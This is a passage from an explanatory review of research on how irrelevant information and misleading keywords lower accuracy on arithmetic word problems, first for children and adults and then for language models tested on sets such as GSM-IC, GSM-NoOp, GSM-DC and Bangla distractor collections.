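The results for the extra step show how hard it was to detect an effect. A second step lowered scores by about 13 percentage points, far more than a distractor did. Yet this difference was not significant (p = 0.08) in one of Hickendorff's analyses, which left out the problems with distractors. It was significant in an analysis of all 32 word problems, where the extra step had an effect of −0.92 on the model's scale and a test statistic of −2.73. Those figures give a standard error of 0.92 / 2.73, or about 0.34. An effect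 has to be roughly twice its standard error to be significant, which here means about 0.66. That is some 70% of the effect of an extra step, or a loss of about 9 percentage points.

The test had as many problems with a distractor as without, and as many with one step as with two, so roughly the same threshold should apply to both comparisons. The distractors lowered the pupils' scores by less than 4 points. The study is therefore good evidence against a large general effect, but it cannot rule out a small one.

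A simpler calculation tests only whether these pupils did worse on these particular problems. Hickendorff reports the averages, the spread of scores, and the correlations between pupils' scores on the different types of problem. If nearly all the pupils completed both sessions, these figures imply a standard error of about 0.8 points for both the 3.8-point loss on one-step problems and the 3.4-point loss on two-step problems. Each loss is more than four times its standard error, so the distractors probably did cause some errors, about one extra wrong answer for every 25 to 30 problems. This calculation doesn't show whether other distractors would have the same effect.

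### Easy distractors, hard arithmetic or better teaching?

The distractors in the Dutch study may have been easy to reject because they counted different things from the numbers pupils needed, such as countries instead of contestants, or DVDs instead of money. A pupil could leave out the 10 in the cycling problem without picturing the race, because "dropped out" suggests subtraction, which takes two numbers, and only two of the numbers count contestants. Mostafavi's distractor, by contrast, was a distance in a problem about distances.

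Difficult arithmetic may also have hidden part of the distractors' effect. Pupils solved 49.0% of the one-step calculations when they appeared as numbers alone and 48.8% when they appeared in a story without a distractor, which suggests that most of their errors were in the calculation. A child who cannot work out 684 − 248 will get the cycling problem wrong with or without the 10 countries. This is clearest among third graders, who solved fewer than one in ten two-step problems even without a distractor, so adding one could not lower their scores much.

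Hickendorff suggests teaching as another explanation. Most Dutch schools follow an approach called Realistic Mathematics Education, in which pupils regularly turn realistic situations into mathematics, so they may have met a wider variety of problems than pupils elsewhere. But the approach does not seem to protect pupils from every superficial cue, since many of the Dutch pupils tested by van der Schoot and colleagues and by Boonen and colleagues got inconsistent compare problems wrong. Practice with unneeded numbers in particular might explain the difference, but testing this would require a comparison with pupils taught in another way.

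The studies conflict less than they seem to. In the Dutch results, a distractor hurt performance much less than an extra step did, which matches Mostafavi's account of Muth's experiment. Mostafavi also found that a distractor hurt performance less than an inconsistent keyword did. A distractor may be a fairly mild difficulty, in which case whether a study finds a significant effect depends on the distractor, the pupils and the number of problems.

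### What makes a distractor harder to ignore

Littlefield and Rieser studied similarity in 1993, and in 2005 Cook and Rieser tracked children's eye movements while the children solved problems with irrelevant information. Mostafavi concludes from each study that how much a distractor confuses children depends on how similar it is to the information they need and on the strategy they use to tell the two apart.

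In the marble problem, a child can reject the number of pockets just because pockets are not marbles, but this would not work if the extra number counted a sister's marbles. Other problems fall in between. If the question is about red apples and the text also mentions some green ones, a child who looks for "apples" will keep the extra number, and one who looks for "red apples" will reject it.

Irrelevant numbers also seem to cause more trouble than irrelevant words. According to Mostafavi, Cook and Rieser found that an unneeded number confused fifth graders more than unneeded details without a number. Englert and colleagues reported the same for children with and without learning disabilities. Ng, Lee and Khng (2017) suggest this is because a child can put an irrelevant number into a calculation, but not an irrelevant word.

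By contrast, Marzocchi and colleagues found in a 2002 Italian study that irrelevant words hurt performance more than irrelevant numbers did. But the problems with extra words were also longer, and the researchers acknowledged that reading comprehension might have influenced the result. Longer texts could make a problem harder for weak readers even if the extra words did not affect which numbers they chose.

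The position of the irrelevant information in a problem may also matter. In *Irrelevant Information and Person Effects of Word-Problem Performance*, Wang (2016) tested 140 third and fifth graders at risk of math difficulties. Position affected their success even after Wang controlled for grade, arithmetic, reasoning, language comprehension and working memory.

In *Rule Induction on Word Problems*, Steacy (1987) gave 57 sixth graders 144 problems, all solvable by the same procedure. Some problems contained extra information, in various places. Some children did well throughout, some did badly throughout, and others improved dramatically from one set of problems to the next. These differences between children seem to have outweighed any effect of the distractors. A child who discovers the procedure no longer needs to decide which numbers matter in each problem, so a long series of similar problems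 may make distractors look less harmful than they are in ordinary schoolwork.

### Failing to suppress the number

A child who uses an unneeded number may not notice that it is irrelevant, or may know this and still fail to inhibit using it, just as a child may fail to inhibit the rule "add if more, subtract if less". If the difficulty is inhibition, children who make this error should still be able to point out which information they need, and they should make more errors when there are more distractors to suppress. Children who don't notice that the number is irrelevant should also have trouble pointing out what they need.

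Passolunghi had looked for problems with inhibition more than twenty years before the study of sneaker prices. For *Working memory and intrusions of irrelevant information*, Passolunghi, Cornoldi and De Liberto (1999) screened 300 fourth graders in Milan and Trieste and chose 15 poor and 18 good problem solvers with similar vocabulary scores. In one task, the children heard several sentences, judged whether each was true and then recalled the last word of each. This task tests working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while processing it.

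Poor solvers recalled fewer of the correct words than good solvers (10.5 on average, against 13.2) and wrongly recalled more words from elsewhere in the sentences (3.6 against 1.1). Both groups produced about 14 words in total, so the poor solvers remembered as much overall but had more trouble leaving out the words they were supposed to drop. They also did as well as the good solvers when they only had to repeat lists of words.

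The researchers found a similar pattern with word problems. The children listened to each problem once and then tried to recall the information they needed to solve it. In one problem, four good friends go to a pizzeria, where each has a pizza for 8,500 lire and a drink for 2,500. The child has to find the bill and the change from 50,000 lire. The prices and the number of friends were relevant, while the friendship and the pizzeria were not. Across the 12 problems, poor solvers recalled fewer relevant details than good solvers (30 versus 40) and more irrelevant ones (9 versus 5).

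Several months later, the researchers tested whether the poor solvers could tell what was relevant by asking children to underline the information they needed in new problems. Poor solvers underlined 95% of the relevant information and good solvers 99%. Poor solvers also underlined 31% of the irrelevant information, against 21% for good solvers, but this difference was not significant. The researchers concluded that poor solvers could identify what they needed and that their main difficulty was suppressing the rest.

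This evidence about distractors is suggestive at best. The irrelevant details in the pizza problem were not extra numbers, so children could not have added them to the bill. With such small groups, the comparison could also have missed a real difference in underlining, and the poor solvers did mark almost a third of the irrelevant information. Passolunghi and colleagues also raise the possibility that poor solvers hold the relevant information less firmly in mind, which would make it harder to distinguish from everything else.

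### Failing to see that the number is irrelevant

Ng, Lee and Khng (2017) favour the other explanation. In *Irrelevant information in math problems need not be inhibited*, they suggest that children may only need to notice such information, rather than inhibit it. According to Mostafavi, they gave fifth graders problems with no irrelevant information, with irrelevant words, and with one or three irrelevant numbers. Only the irrelevant numbers made the problems harder, and three made them no harder than one did.

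They attribute this partly to number-grabbing, a form of direct translation. A child who grabs numbers will get the problem wrong with just one irrelevant number, so adding two more makes no difference. If children instead had to ignore each irrelevant number separately, three should be worse than one. A child who ignored any given distractor nine times out of ten would ignore all three only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of the time. The lack of such a drop suggests that a child either checks whether each number matters or checks none of them, although three similar distractors might also be easier to notice and prompt a child to check.

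Research on individual abilities only weakly supports either side. In *Cognitive and Linguistic Predictors of Mathematical Word Problems* (2016), Wang, Fuchs and Fuchs tested 701 second graders. Language, working memory and earlier skill in arithmetic and word problems predicted success both with and without irrelevant information. Nonverbal reasoning, the ability to find patterns and rules without relying on words, predicted success only on problems with irrelevant information. This fits the idea that children have to work out what is relevant. If suppression were the main difficulty, one might have expected working memory to be the predictor that differed between the two kinds of problem.

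But an ability can significantly predict success on one kind of problem and not on another even when the two relationships are almost equally strong. Hickendorff tested for a difference directly in Dutch pupils and found that nonverbal reasoning, working memory and two measures of reading comprehension were each about as closely related to success with a distractor as without one. These pupils were older than the second graders, so reasoning may matter more while children are still learning how word problems work.

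In Chicago, second graders with better verbal and visual working memory used fewer unneeded numbers, but they also chose fewer wrong operations and made fewer calculation errors. Working memory seems to help with word problems in general, so these results are not specific evidence for suppression either. Working memory is also different from inhibition, which Hickendorff did not measure.

As suggested earlier for the marble problem, a child may also see that a number is irrelevant but believe the answer has to include it. Such a child would underline the right information, as the poor solvers in Italy mostly did, and still give a wrong answer, even though inhibition had not failed. The same belief could partly explain why children give answers to problems that cannot be answered.

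Researchers could separate these explanations by having children cross out the numbers they don't need before they calculate. In the marble problem about Mia and Ben, a child who doesn't cross out the 3 pockets and answers 5 has probably not seen that they are irrelevant. A child who crosses them out and still answers 5 has seen this, but either failed to suppress the 3 or thought the answer had to include it. Asking the child why they answered 5 should help distinguish between these last two explanations. Crossing out numbers might change how children solve the problems, so the experiment would also need a group that solves them without crossing anything out.

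### Do unneeded numbers still interfere in adults?

Adults can usually see without help that a number in a simple story is irrelevant. Mattarella-Micke and Beilock (2010) asked whether such a number could still interfere with their arithmetic when they left it out of the calculation. In one of the problems, an architect named Alexis picks up 16 sketches and takes the elevator 7 floors. Each floor is 9 feet tall, and the solver has to find how many feet she travels.

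The answer is 7 × 9 = 63, but the 16 in the story equals 7 + 9. Seeing 7 and 9 together may bring their sum to mind as well as their product, and the 16 could strengthen that wrong answer. The researchers expected more interference when Alexis picks the sketches up than when she sets them aside, because readers keep objects in mind more easily when a character has them close by. Two experiments showed this pattern, with multiplication errors about 5 percentage points higher in the critical condition, but they had only 38 and 21 participants.

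Jarosz and Jaeger, in *Inconsistent operations* (2019), proposed that the wording caused the interference. "Picked up" suggests addition and "put down" suggests subtraction, which might interfere with division because some people divide by repeated subtraction. In three experiments, participants made more errors on division problems when the character was separated from the irrelevant objects. The effect remained when the researchers removed the irrelevant numbers but kept the words. They did not find the earlier effect on multiplication.

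A larger replication, with 205 undergraduates in one experiment and 359 in another, found neither effect. The second experiment compared sentences with a number, such as one about putting nail polish on 5 fingers, with sentences about "some fingers". Participants made errors on 5.4% of the multiplication problems when the sentence had a number and 4.6% when it did not. The difference was barely significant in a standard test, but a Bayesian analysis, which compares how well the data fit an effect and no effect, favoured the latter.

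The participants' errors also did not match the predictions. Of the 1,463 wrong answers from the two experiments that the researchers could classify, participants had added in only 18 and subtracted in 10. In most of the others, they had multiplied when they should have divided, or had chosen the right operation but miscalculated.

The stories given to adults put the unneeded number in an opening scene, before the facts the solver needed. The number may be easy to ignore there, since Mostafavi cites work by Voyer in which extra information at the start of a problem made no difference. The replication also excluded people who solved fewer than half of the problems, 40 of 247 volunteers in the first experiment and 64 of 425 in the second. This removed people who were not trying, but may also have removed the adults most likely to use every number in the text.

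## How do language models fail when a problem contains irrelevant information?

Language models also solve fewer word problems when researchers add information that the solution does not need. Accuracy has fallen by 3 to more than 60 percentage points, depending on the model and the information added. Most of the models in these experiments were small or are now old, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

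### One extra sentence

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) built a problem set called GSM-IC from GSM8K, a collection of more than 8,000 school word problems often used to test language models. They selected 100 problems that a model could solve with at least one of their prompting methods, and added an irrelevant sentence to each, just before the question.

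In one problem, Jeanne wants to go on three fairground rides that cost 5, 4 and 4 tickets. She has 5 tickets, so she needs 13 − 5 = 8 more. The researchers varied the added sentence in three ways:

- The topic could be close to the story, such as how far someone rides to the bus station, or unrelated, such as someone's shoe size.
- The person could have a link to a character, like Jeanne's neighbour, or be a stranger called Ada.
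- The number could be within a factor of ten of one in the problem or its solution, or far outside that range.

These combinations produced 58,052 problems, and the researchers tested two OpenAI models from 2022 on a random sample of 4,000. When asked to reason step by step, code-davinci-002 solved 95% of the original problems but only 72% of those with an extra sentence. The other model, text-davinci-003, fell from 80% to 68%.

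The topic of the irrelevant sentence mattered most. code-davinci-002 solved 81% of the problems when the sentence was off topic and 63% when it was on topic. Its accuracy fell from 77% to 68% when the sentence mentioned a person linked to the story, and from 75% to 70% when it contained a number similar in size to those in the problem. For text-davinci-003, only the topic made a clear difference.

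Shi and colleagues also report that code-davinci-002 solved 6 of the 100 problems in every version they tried. That figure makes the model seem less accurate than it was, because they tried an average of 40 versions of each problem. If its errors were independent, a model with a 95% chance of solving any one version would solve all 40 only about 13% of the time.

The researchers' choice of problems may also exaggerate the drop. They kept only problems that a model had solved, probably including some it solved by luck, and any change to the text could have turned those into errors. But this luck cannot explain why on-topic sentences did more harm than off-topic ones, since the researchers added both kinds to the same set of problems.

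The extra sentence caused several kinds of error. In one problem, a bar of soap costs $8 and lasts Maria two months, so a year's supply costs 6 × 8 = $48. The extra sentence said that a neighbour buys shampoo every 10 months. With one set of instructions, the model used the 10 and answered $960. With another, it left out the 10 but did not account for each bar lasting two months, and answered 12 × 8 = $96. An extra sentence can therefore cause an error even when its number isn't used in the calculation, and a researcher who looks only for answers that use the number would miss that error.

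Correct answers can also be misleading, because a model could reach them by copying an irrelevant number. In one version of Jeanne's problem, her neighbour rides 8 kilometres to the bus station, and the correct answer is also 8.

### Statements that seem to matter

Many of the sentences in GSM-IC are easy for an adult to dismiss. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) wrote statements that seem more relevant. They first turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates, so a program could change names and numbers, and made 50 versions of each. They then made another set, GSM-NoOp, by adding statements that look important but require no operation.

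In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. The irrelevant detail is that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average. Oliver has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's much smaller Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six models, all released in 2024. Both columns use problems with new names and numbers.

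| Model | Kind | Without the statement | With the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Small | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | Small | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Medium | 88.3 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | Large | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | Reasoning model | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | Reasoning model | 92.7 | 77.4 |

The small models failed on most of the problems with an added irrelevant statement. The strongest model, o1-preview, still solved about five-sixths as many problems with the statement as without it.

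Mirzadeh and colleagues think the models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning formally. A model that had often seen phrases like "five of them were smaller" in subtraction problems might subtract without considering whether small kiwis still count toward the total. The researchers also saw models multiply whenever a problem mentioned a discount.

This would be a form of direct translation. But as with the pockets in the marble problem, a solver might see that the small kiwis still count and guess that the question writer wants them subtracted.

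### Are the added statements really irrelevant?

That defence is weak for some of the problems. In one GSM-NoOp problem, Liam buys school supplies that cost $291 at the prices given. The question is how much he should pay now, assuming that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90, which is what he would have paid last year.

In another problem, someone buys 10 loaves at $9 each and 10 muffins at $3 each. The solver must find how much more the loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate" 3 loaves and 2 muffins. The intended answer is $90 − $30 = $60. o1-preview and o1-mini counted only the food the buyer would keep and answered $63 − $24 = $39. The plan to donate is part of the question, so a reader could reasonably think it should affect the answer.

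Sometimes a solver has to do part of the calculation to find out whether a statement is relevant. *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five friends share a restaurant bill, and the restaurant adds a $5 fee to bills over $26. The bill comes to $25, so the fee doesn't apply, but the solver has to add up the bill to know that, which takes a different ability from ignoring an obviously irrelevant detail such as a shoe size.

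An added statement can also be true and useful but unnecessary. In *BanglaMATH*, Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2025) used a problem in which Sentu has more toy cars than Mintu. If Sentu gave Mintu two cars, they would have the same number. Instead, Sentu takes two from Mintu and then has twice as many as Mintu, so Mintu started with 10 and Sentu with 14. The added statement is that they had fewer than 25 cars in total, which could help a solver check the answer.

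Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash solved the original problem, but with the added statement it answered 6 and 10. Those numbers would leave Sentu with three times as many cars as Mintu after taking two, so the answer is wrong. The model treated a condition that many pairs of numbers meet as a reason to change a correct answer, which is different from failing to ignore irrelevant information.

Mirzadeh and colleagues gave models eight solved GSM-NoOp problems before each new one, and every solution ignored the added statement. A model that failed only because the problem was ambiguous should have learned from these examples what the question writer wanted. Llama 3 8B did no better with the examples, and a Phi-3 model did slightly worse. Ambiguity is therefore unlikely to be the main reason these small models failed, although a stronger model might have learned more from the examples.

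Shi and colleagues found that expectations about what is relevant explain some of the errors on GSM-IC. Telling code-davinci-002 that it could ignore irrelevant information raised its accuracy from 72% to 78%, recovering only about a quarter of the accuracy lost when irrelevant information was added.

### Familiar problems and small samples

GSM8K is public, so models may have seen its problems and solutions during training. A model that has memorised a solution might then fail on an altered version of the problem just because that version is unfamiliar. This is especially a concern for GSM-IC, because its problems come from GSM8K's training set.

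The problems in GSM-NoOp are a better test. Some models did worse when Mirzadeh and colleagues changed only the names and numbers. Gemma 2 9B, for example, fell from 87% to 79%, which could be a sign of memorisation. But GPT-4o scored 95% on both the original and altered problems, and fell to 63% only when the problems included an irrelevant statement. The loss of memorised answers can't explain that drop, although GPT-4o might still have memorised solution methods.

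Chance is a more plausible explanation for the small drops than for the large ones. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov argue that the drops from changing only names and numbers are not statistically significant if we also treat the original 100 problems as a sample. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that this follows from those assumptions but don't share them.

The dispute does not affect the main GSM-NoOp results, because those drops are much larger. Even if we treat the 50 versions of each template as a single question, o1-preview's drop of 15.3 points is roughly three times its standard error of about 4.9 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

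### Wrong path or wrong arithmetic?

A wrong final answer does not show whether the model used the wrong quantities or miscalculated with the right ones. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GSM-DC, a set of problems that separates these errors.

A program builds a graph in which each point is a quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity depends on another. It marks the path that leads to the answer, adds distractors off that path, and then turns the whole graph into sentences. For example, a problem might state how many marbles Mia has, define Ben's number in terms of Mia's, and define a sister's number in terms of Ben's. If the question is about Ben's marbles, the sister's are a distractor, even though their number depends on his.

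In one problem, an arts campus has 3 branches of one supermarket, and a science park has 1 more branch than that, but of a different supermarket. The question is how many the science park has. The hardest version surrounds these two facts with 14 irrelevant ones, many of them about the same places and supermarkets.

The researchers know the correct path, so they can check a model's written solution automatically in three ways:

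- Path accuracy requires the solution to include every quantity it needs and no others, even if the arithmetic is wrong.
- Step accuracy also requires every calculation to be correct.
- Final-answer accuracy looks only at the answer.

All the arithmetic wraps around at 5, so 3 + 2 is 0 and 3 − 4 is 4. In one problem, GPT-4o-mini chose exactly the right quantities, so its path was correct, but it calculated 3 − 4 as 0, which made its step and its answer wrong.

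The researchers tested six models on problems with up to 15 distractors. On five-step problems, step accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with 15 for xAI's Grok-3-Beta, and from 26% to 2% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Distractors also lowered accuracy more on problems with more steps.

Final-answer accuracy stayed relatively high for all the models, so these figures do not mean that GPT-4.1 gave the wrong answer 98% of the time. A solution that works out the sister's marbles along the way but answers correctly about Ben fails on path accuracy, although a teacher would probably accept it. A guess also has a one-in-five chance of being right, because there are only five possible answers.

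The clearest comparison of the two kinds of error comes from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model that the researchers trained on problems of this type without distractors. On new problems with up to 15 steps, its step accuracy was 82% without distractors and 36% with them. With distractors, its main difficulty was choosing which quantities to use. It followed the right path in 41% of the problems, so it chose a wrong path in 59% and miscalculated on the right path in about 5%.

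Distractors may also have affected the arithmetic. When the model followed the right path despite distractors, it still miscalculated about 13% of the time, compared with about 2% for a version trained on problems with distractors. The researchers conclude that irrelevant information disrupts calculation as well as the choice of path. But the two versions followed the right path on different numbers of problems, and some problems have harder arithmetic, so the comparison is not exact.

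GSM-DC lets researchers control distractors precisely, but its problems are unlike those in a school textbook. The sentences are stilted, the arithmetic is unusual, and the model has to learn these conventions from five examples and a set of instructions. The experiments also included no reasoning models. The results are good evidence that extra quantities make it harder for a model to follow the correct solution path, but the percentages would probably differ for ordinary word problems.

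### Which distractors do the most harm?

Yang, Li and colleagues criticise earlier collections because many of their distractors are too easy to spot. In one problem from a collection called GSM-8K-Adv, a pet shop has 38 Siamese cats and 25 house cats and sells 45 of them. The distractor is that the humidity in the shop rises from 50% to 70%. In a GSM-IC problem about the ages of Jessica and Claire, the distractor is about Claire's father, who is not mentioned elsewhere in the problem, and it implies that he was 14 when Claire was born.

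The researchers had a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, write distractors that fit the story better. In one problem, Albert eats 2 large pizzas with 16 slices each and 2 small ones with 8 slices each, and the text also mentions that a medium pizza has 12 slices. He eats 32 + 16 = 48 slices. The 12 is also a number of slices, so a solver can't reject it by its unit.

They then tested Llama 2 7B, an older small model. It solved 62% of the original GSM8K problems, 56% of those in GSM-8K-Adv and 40% of the new ones. This fits the idea that related distractors lower accuracy more, but the size of the drop is uncertain because GPT-3.5-turbo also checked the problems and may have missed some in which the added information changed the correct answer. A model that solved such a problem correctly would have been marked wrong.

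Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026), in *†DAGGER*, compared different kinds of distractor directly. They used 1,250 problems in Bangla, a language with nearly 250 million speakers, from two existing collections called MGSM and MSVAMP. They made up to three new versions of each problem, with a different kind of distractor in each. The marble problem can illustrate all three:

- A related-entity distractor gives the same sort of quantity for someone else, such as the number of marbles Mia's sister has.
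- An orthogonal-attribute distractor describes something else about the same objects, such as how much each marble weighs.
- A null-effect event changes nothing, such as Mia planning to give away 2 marbles but then keeping them.

GPT-4.1 and a native speaker checked that the distractors left the answers unchanged, and 3,685 new problems passed both checks.

Models made the most errors with related-entity distractors. Across the groups of models, error rates were 46% to 94% with these distractors, 24% to 81% with orthogonal attributes and 27% to 86% with null-effect events. These figures include mistakes the models would have made anyway, but all three kinds of distractor used the same original problems, so their error rates can be compared. Children also seem to find distractors more confusing when the distractors resemble the information needed.

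The next table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models, with all three kinds of distractor combined. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Model | MGSM, original | MGSM, distractors | MSVAMP, original | MSVAMP, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 38.4 | 13.7 | 53.7 | 13.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 49.2 | 22.2 | 54.7 | 26.9 |
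| Gemma 3 12B | 76.8 | 54.3 | 72.3 | 48.7 |
| Qwen 3 8B (reasoning model) | 88.0 | 70.5 | 81.1 | 66.9 |

The smallest drop in the study was 3 points, for Qwen 2.5 7B on MGSM. The model solved only 26% of those problems without distractors, so the small drop is not a sign of robustness.

The larger GPT-4.1 solved about 65% of the MGSM problems with distractors and 63% of the MSVAMP ones. These scores do not measure how much harm the distractors did, since GPT-4.1 may also have had trouble with the language or the instructions. On MGSM's original English problems, its accuracy was 78% with one set of worked examples and instructions and between 80% and 90% with others. Changing the examples and instructions can therefore affect accuracy almost as much as some distractors do, so a fair comparison has to keep both the same.

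Prama and colleagues tested two stronger models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, in June 2025 on 60 school problems in Bangla, with up to four distractors added to each. Both models' accuracy fell by about 20% with two distractors, and DeepSeek V3 did worse than Gemini with more than two.

The size of this drop is very uncertain because there were only 60 problems. If a model's accuracy fell from 80% to 60%, the margin of error on that drop would be about 16 percentage points. At least one of the added statements was the useful one about the total number of toy cars. The models did about 6.5% better when the researchers translated the original problems into English, so distractors might also reduce accuracy less in English.

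### Does longer reasoning help?

Reasoning models have usually handled distractors better than other models. o1-preview lost about half as many points as GPT-4o on GSM-NoOp, and Qwen 3 8B did much better in Bangla than Llama 3 8B, a model of the same size. These models also differ in age and training, so longer reasoning may not be the only cause.

Distractors also make reasoning models write more. Qwen 3 8B averaged about 1,800 tokens on original MSVAMP problems and about 3,500 on problems with distractors. Even with the extra reasoning, it made more mistakes on the problems with distractors.

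Gema and colleagues found in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) that accuracy sometimes falls as models reason longer, a pattern they call inverse scaling. They counted a trend only if accuracy changed by more than 2% and the confidence intervals did not overlap. On the Misleading Math test, some models did worse with longer reasoning, while others stayed about the same or improved.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports a more consistent pattern on tasks other than arithmetic word problems. For each question, the researchers generated five answers, sorted them by length and compared their accuracy. Without distractors, answers with longer reasoning were more accurate on two sets of tasks and less accurate on two others. With distractors chosen to look relevant, answers with longer reasoning were less accurate than those with shorter reasoning on all four sets, for every model tested.

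Comparing answers to the same question stops hard questions from distorting the result, but it does not show that longer reasoning caused the errors. A model that has already made an error may detect a contradiction and write more to resolve it. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to control the length of the reasoning, for example by setting different length limits for the same problem.

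### What is known about the strongest models?

The evidence that irrelevant information causes errors is strongest for small models not trained for long reasoning. They did much worse with distractors on several collections of problems, in English and Bangla, and the main objections do not explain the largest drops. Early and small reasoning models did better but still lost about 14 to 28 points. Large models not trained for long reasoning, such as GPT-4o, also had clear difficulties.

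None of these word-problem experiments included the strongest models of late 2026. o1-preview dates from 2024, and the 2026 study by Al Nazi and colleagues used mostly small models. The results do not show whether today's best models would still subtract the small kiwis. Stronger models generally did better on GSM-NoOp, which suggests that newer ones would make fewer such errors, but it is unclear how many they would still make.

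Running the old tests on new models would only partly answer the question. GSM-IC and the GSM-Symbolic templates are public, so developers may have included them in training data, deliberately or not. A model that correctly answers 190 to the kiwi problem may have learned to ignore distractors in general, or it may have seen that problem before. New problems would be a better test, especially if people had first checked that the added information is irrelevant.

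We don't know how many people would make the same mistakes, because the studies that introduced these word problems do not report human scores on them. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that they would not expect a schoolchild who understands mathematics to be so sensitive to a change of names, but they did not test any children.

The Dutch pupils in Hickendorff's study lost a smaller share of their accuracy to distractors than o1-preview did on GSM-NoOp, but most of the pupils' distractors were easier to reject. The study didn't include the GSM-NoOp problem about Oliver's kiwis, and some pupils might also have subtracted the five small ones.

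## Do keywords mislead models as they mislead children?

Language models released in 2023 solved fewer word problems when a keyword suggested the wrong operation, as children do. The most direct evidence comes from *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving*, in which Opedal, Stolfo and colleagues looked for three effects known from research on children. Children do worse when a keyword is misleading, when a problem compares two amounts instead of describing a gain or loss, and when the arithmetic requires carrying. Most of the models showed the first two effects, but the third hardly appeared. The researchers tested no children, so their results don't show whether the effects are as large in models as in children.

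### Five hundred matched pairs

Opedal and colleagues wrote new problems because models may have seen published ones in training. Their program starts from a formal description of who owns what and how the quantities relate. It fills in names, objects and numbers, and turns each part of the description into a sentence with a hand-written template. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then corrects mistakes such as "watchs". The researchers checked 100 problems for each of the three tests and found no errors.

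Starting from a description lets researchers change one feature of a problem and keep everything else the same. In one consistent problem, Avery has 15 desks and buys 18 more, and Natalie has 16 fewer than Avery, so Natalie has 15 + 18 − 16 = 17 desks. The inconsistent version would state that Avery has 16 more desks than Natalie. The answer is still 17, but a solver who sees "more" and adds gets 49.

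Each test used 500 such pairs. A pair scores 1 if the model solves only the version that is easier for children, −1 if it solves only the other version, and 0 if it solves both or neither. The average score is the size of the effect:

effect = average of (Y for the easier version − Y for the harder version)

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model solves 335 consistent problems and 143 inconsistent ones, the effect is (335 − 143) / 500, or 38.4 percentage points.

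The models included Meta's LLaMA2, Mistral AI's Mistral and Mixtral, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, all first released in 2023. The researchers tested LLaMA2, Mistral and Mixtral in both a base version, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests. In the direct condition, they took the first number in a model's output as its answer. In the other condition, they added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, and the model wrote out its reasoning before giving an answer.

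### A larger gap with step-by-step reasoning

The consistency effect appeared in 20 of 23 tests across different models and ways of prompting. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the eight LLaMA2, Mistral and Mixtral models. "Chat" and "Instruct" mark the instruction-tuned versions.

| Model | Direct, consistent | Direct, inconsistent | Step by step, consistent | Step by step, inconsistent |
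|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 9.6 | 4.8 | 16.4 | 6.0 |
| LLaMA2 13B | 17.2 | 14.0 | 30.2 | 8.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 17.8 | 12.0 | 36.4 | 16.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 23.0 | 17.0 | 62.4 | 42.2 |
| LLaMA2 7B Chat | 14.2 | 10.8 | 66.8 | 38.6 |
| LLaMA2 13B Chat | 16.4 | 11.8 | 67.0 | 28.6 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.6 | 14.2 | 61.8 | 33.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 23.4 | 21.8 | 85.4 | 71.6 |

Step-by-step prompting usually raised accuracy, but it helped much more with consistent problems than with inconsistent ones. For LLaMA2 13B Chat, the gap in accuracy between the two types grew from 4.6 to 38.4 points. The base version of the model solved fewer inconsistent problems with step-by-step prompting (8.6%) than without it (14.0%). GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest model in the study, solved 90.4% of consistent and 72.4% of inconsistent problems with step-by-step prompting. GPT-3.5 Turbo was an exception,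 although its results are harder to interpret because it had also corrected the grammar of the problems.

Part of the wider gap may come from higher accuracy. The problems had up to five steps, and most direct answers were wrong whatever the wording, so misleading keywords could cause few additional errors. When LLaMA2 13B Chat answered directly, it solved 72% as many inconsistent problems as consistent ones. If that ratio had stayed the same with step-by-step prompting, the model would have solved about 48% of the inconsistent problems, leaving a gap of 19 points, half the actual gap.

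The ratio fell in all eight models, so the wording also did more harm in relative terms. Lucky guesses may have slightly inflated the ratios for direct answers, since luck helps equally with both wordings. Still, writing out the steps did not protect these models from the misleading wording.

Some children show a similar gap, such as the Italian pupils who worked out the price of sneakers, for whom it was about 50 points. But the pupils' problems had different wording and fewer steps, and Opedal and colleagues warn against comparing their accuracy figures with children's.

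Researchers do not appear to have repeated this test on models from 2025 or 2026. Strohmaier and colleagues describe current models as excellent solvers that have perfected what students also do well, solving word problems without making sense of them. But a solver that only matched keywords to operations would fail inconsistent comparisons, even if it did well on other problems. The near-perfect scores of newer models on standard problems could therefore mean that the effect has shrunk or that those problems include few inconsistent comparisons, and testing the models on new matched pairs would show which.

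### Following the keyword or misreading the sentence?

The consistency effect in models, as in children, could come from following the keyword or from a failed attempt to rearrange the sentence. Opedal and colleagues recorded only whether each answer was right, but even counting how often models gave the wrong answer 49 would not have separated the two explanations, because both predict it.

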